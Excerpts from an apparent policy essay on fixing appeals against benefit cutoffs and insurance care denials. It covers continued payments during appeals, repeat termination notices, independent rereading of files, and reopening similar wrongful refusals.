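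Suppose 100 people appeal after an agency ends their allowance of $600 a month. Appeals take three months, and 40 succeed. If the agency keeps paying everyone during the appeals, it pays $108,000 to people who turn out not to qualify. If it stops, it withholds $72,000 from people who do qualify. The first sum is larger, but the agency could recover some of it. People who miss three months' rent may lose their homes before the back payment arrives. The agency should tell people before they appeal whether they would have to repay the money if they lose, because the prospect of a debt could put off someone with a good case.

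A patient refused admission has no existing payment to continue, so her insurer could instead approve the stay provisionally and bear the cost until it decides her appeal.

The result of a successful appeal also has to last. The Center for Medicare Advocacy (2026) describes patients who won an appeal to keep their coverage and received a new termination notice within days. One of its clients, an 80-year-old woman recovering from a hip operation, had to file more than ten appeals. In July 2026 two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) asked UnitedHealthcare how often it denies care again after a patient has won. An insurer could avoid most repeat appeals by requiring evidence that the patient's condition has changed before it issues a new notice.

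### A fresh reading and a search for similar cases

The reviewer on appeal should record her own view of the full file and any new evidence before she sees the score, the summary, the draft letter or the first decision. She can then read the original reasons and explain where she disagrees.

At the benefits agency, officers refuse 294 of every 300 flagged claims. If 18% of those claimants appeal, the agency has 53 files to reread. At 80 minutes each, that takes about 71 hours, which the agency can manage if it plans for it. The reviewer shouldn't report to the manager whose refusals she is checking.

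Miranda Yaver, a health policy researcher whom Connole interviewed, proposes that insurers explain every reversal by stating whether the first decision was wrong, a billing code was incorrect or the patient's condition had changed. An institution can use these explanations to find other people with the same problem. Suppose the agency reverses three refusals in a month because the summaries left out a specialist's letter. It searches its records and finds 140 refusals with the same omission, but claimants appealed only 12 of them. It should reopen the other 128 itself and pay what it owes, without repeating the Dutch and Australian schemes' demand that people prove their claims again.

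Denials of medical care are harder to correct this way. An insurer that reopens a six-month-old denial can repay a family that bought the nursing care itself, but if the patient went home without it, the rehabilitation she needed then may no longer help her.
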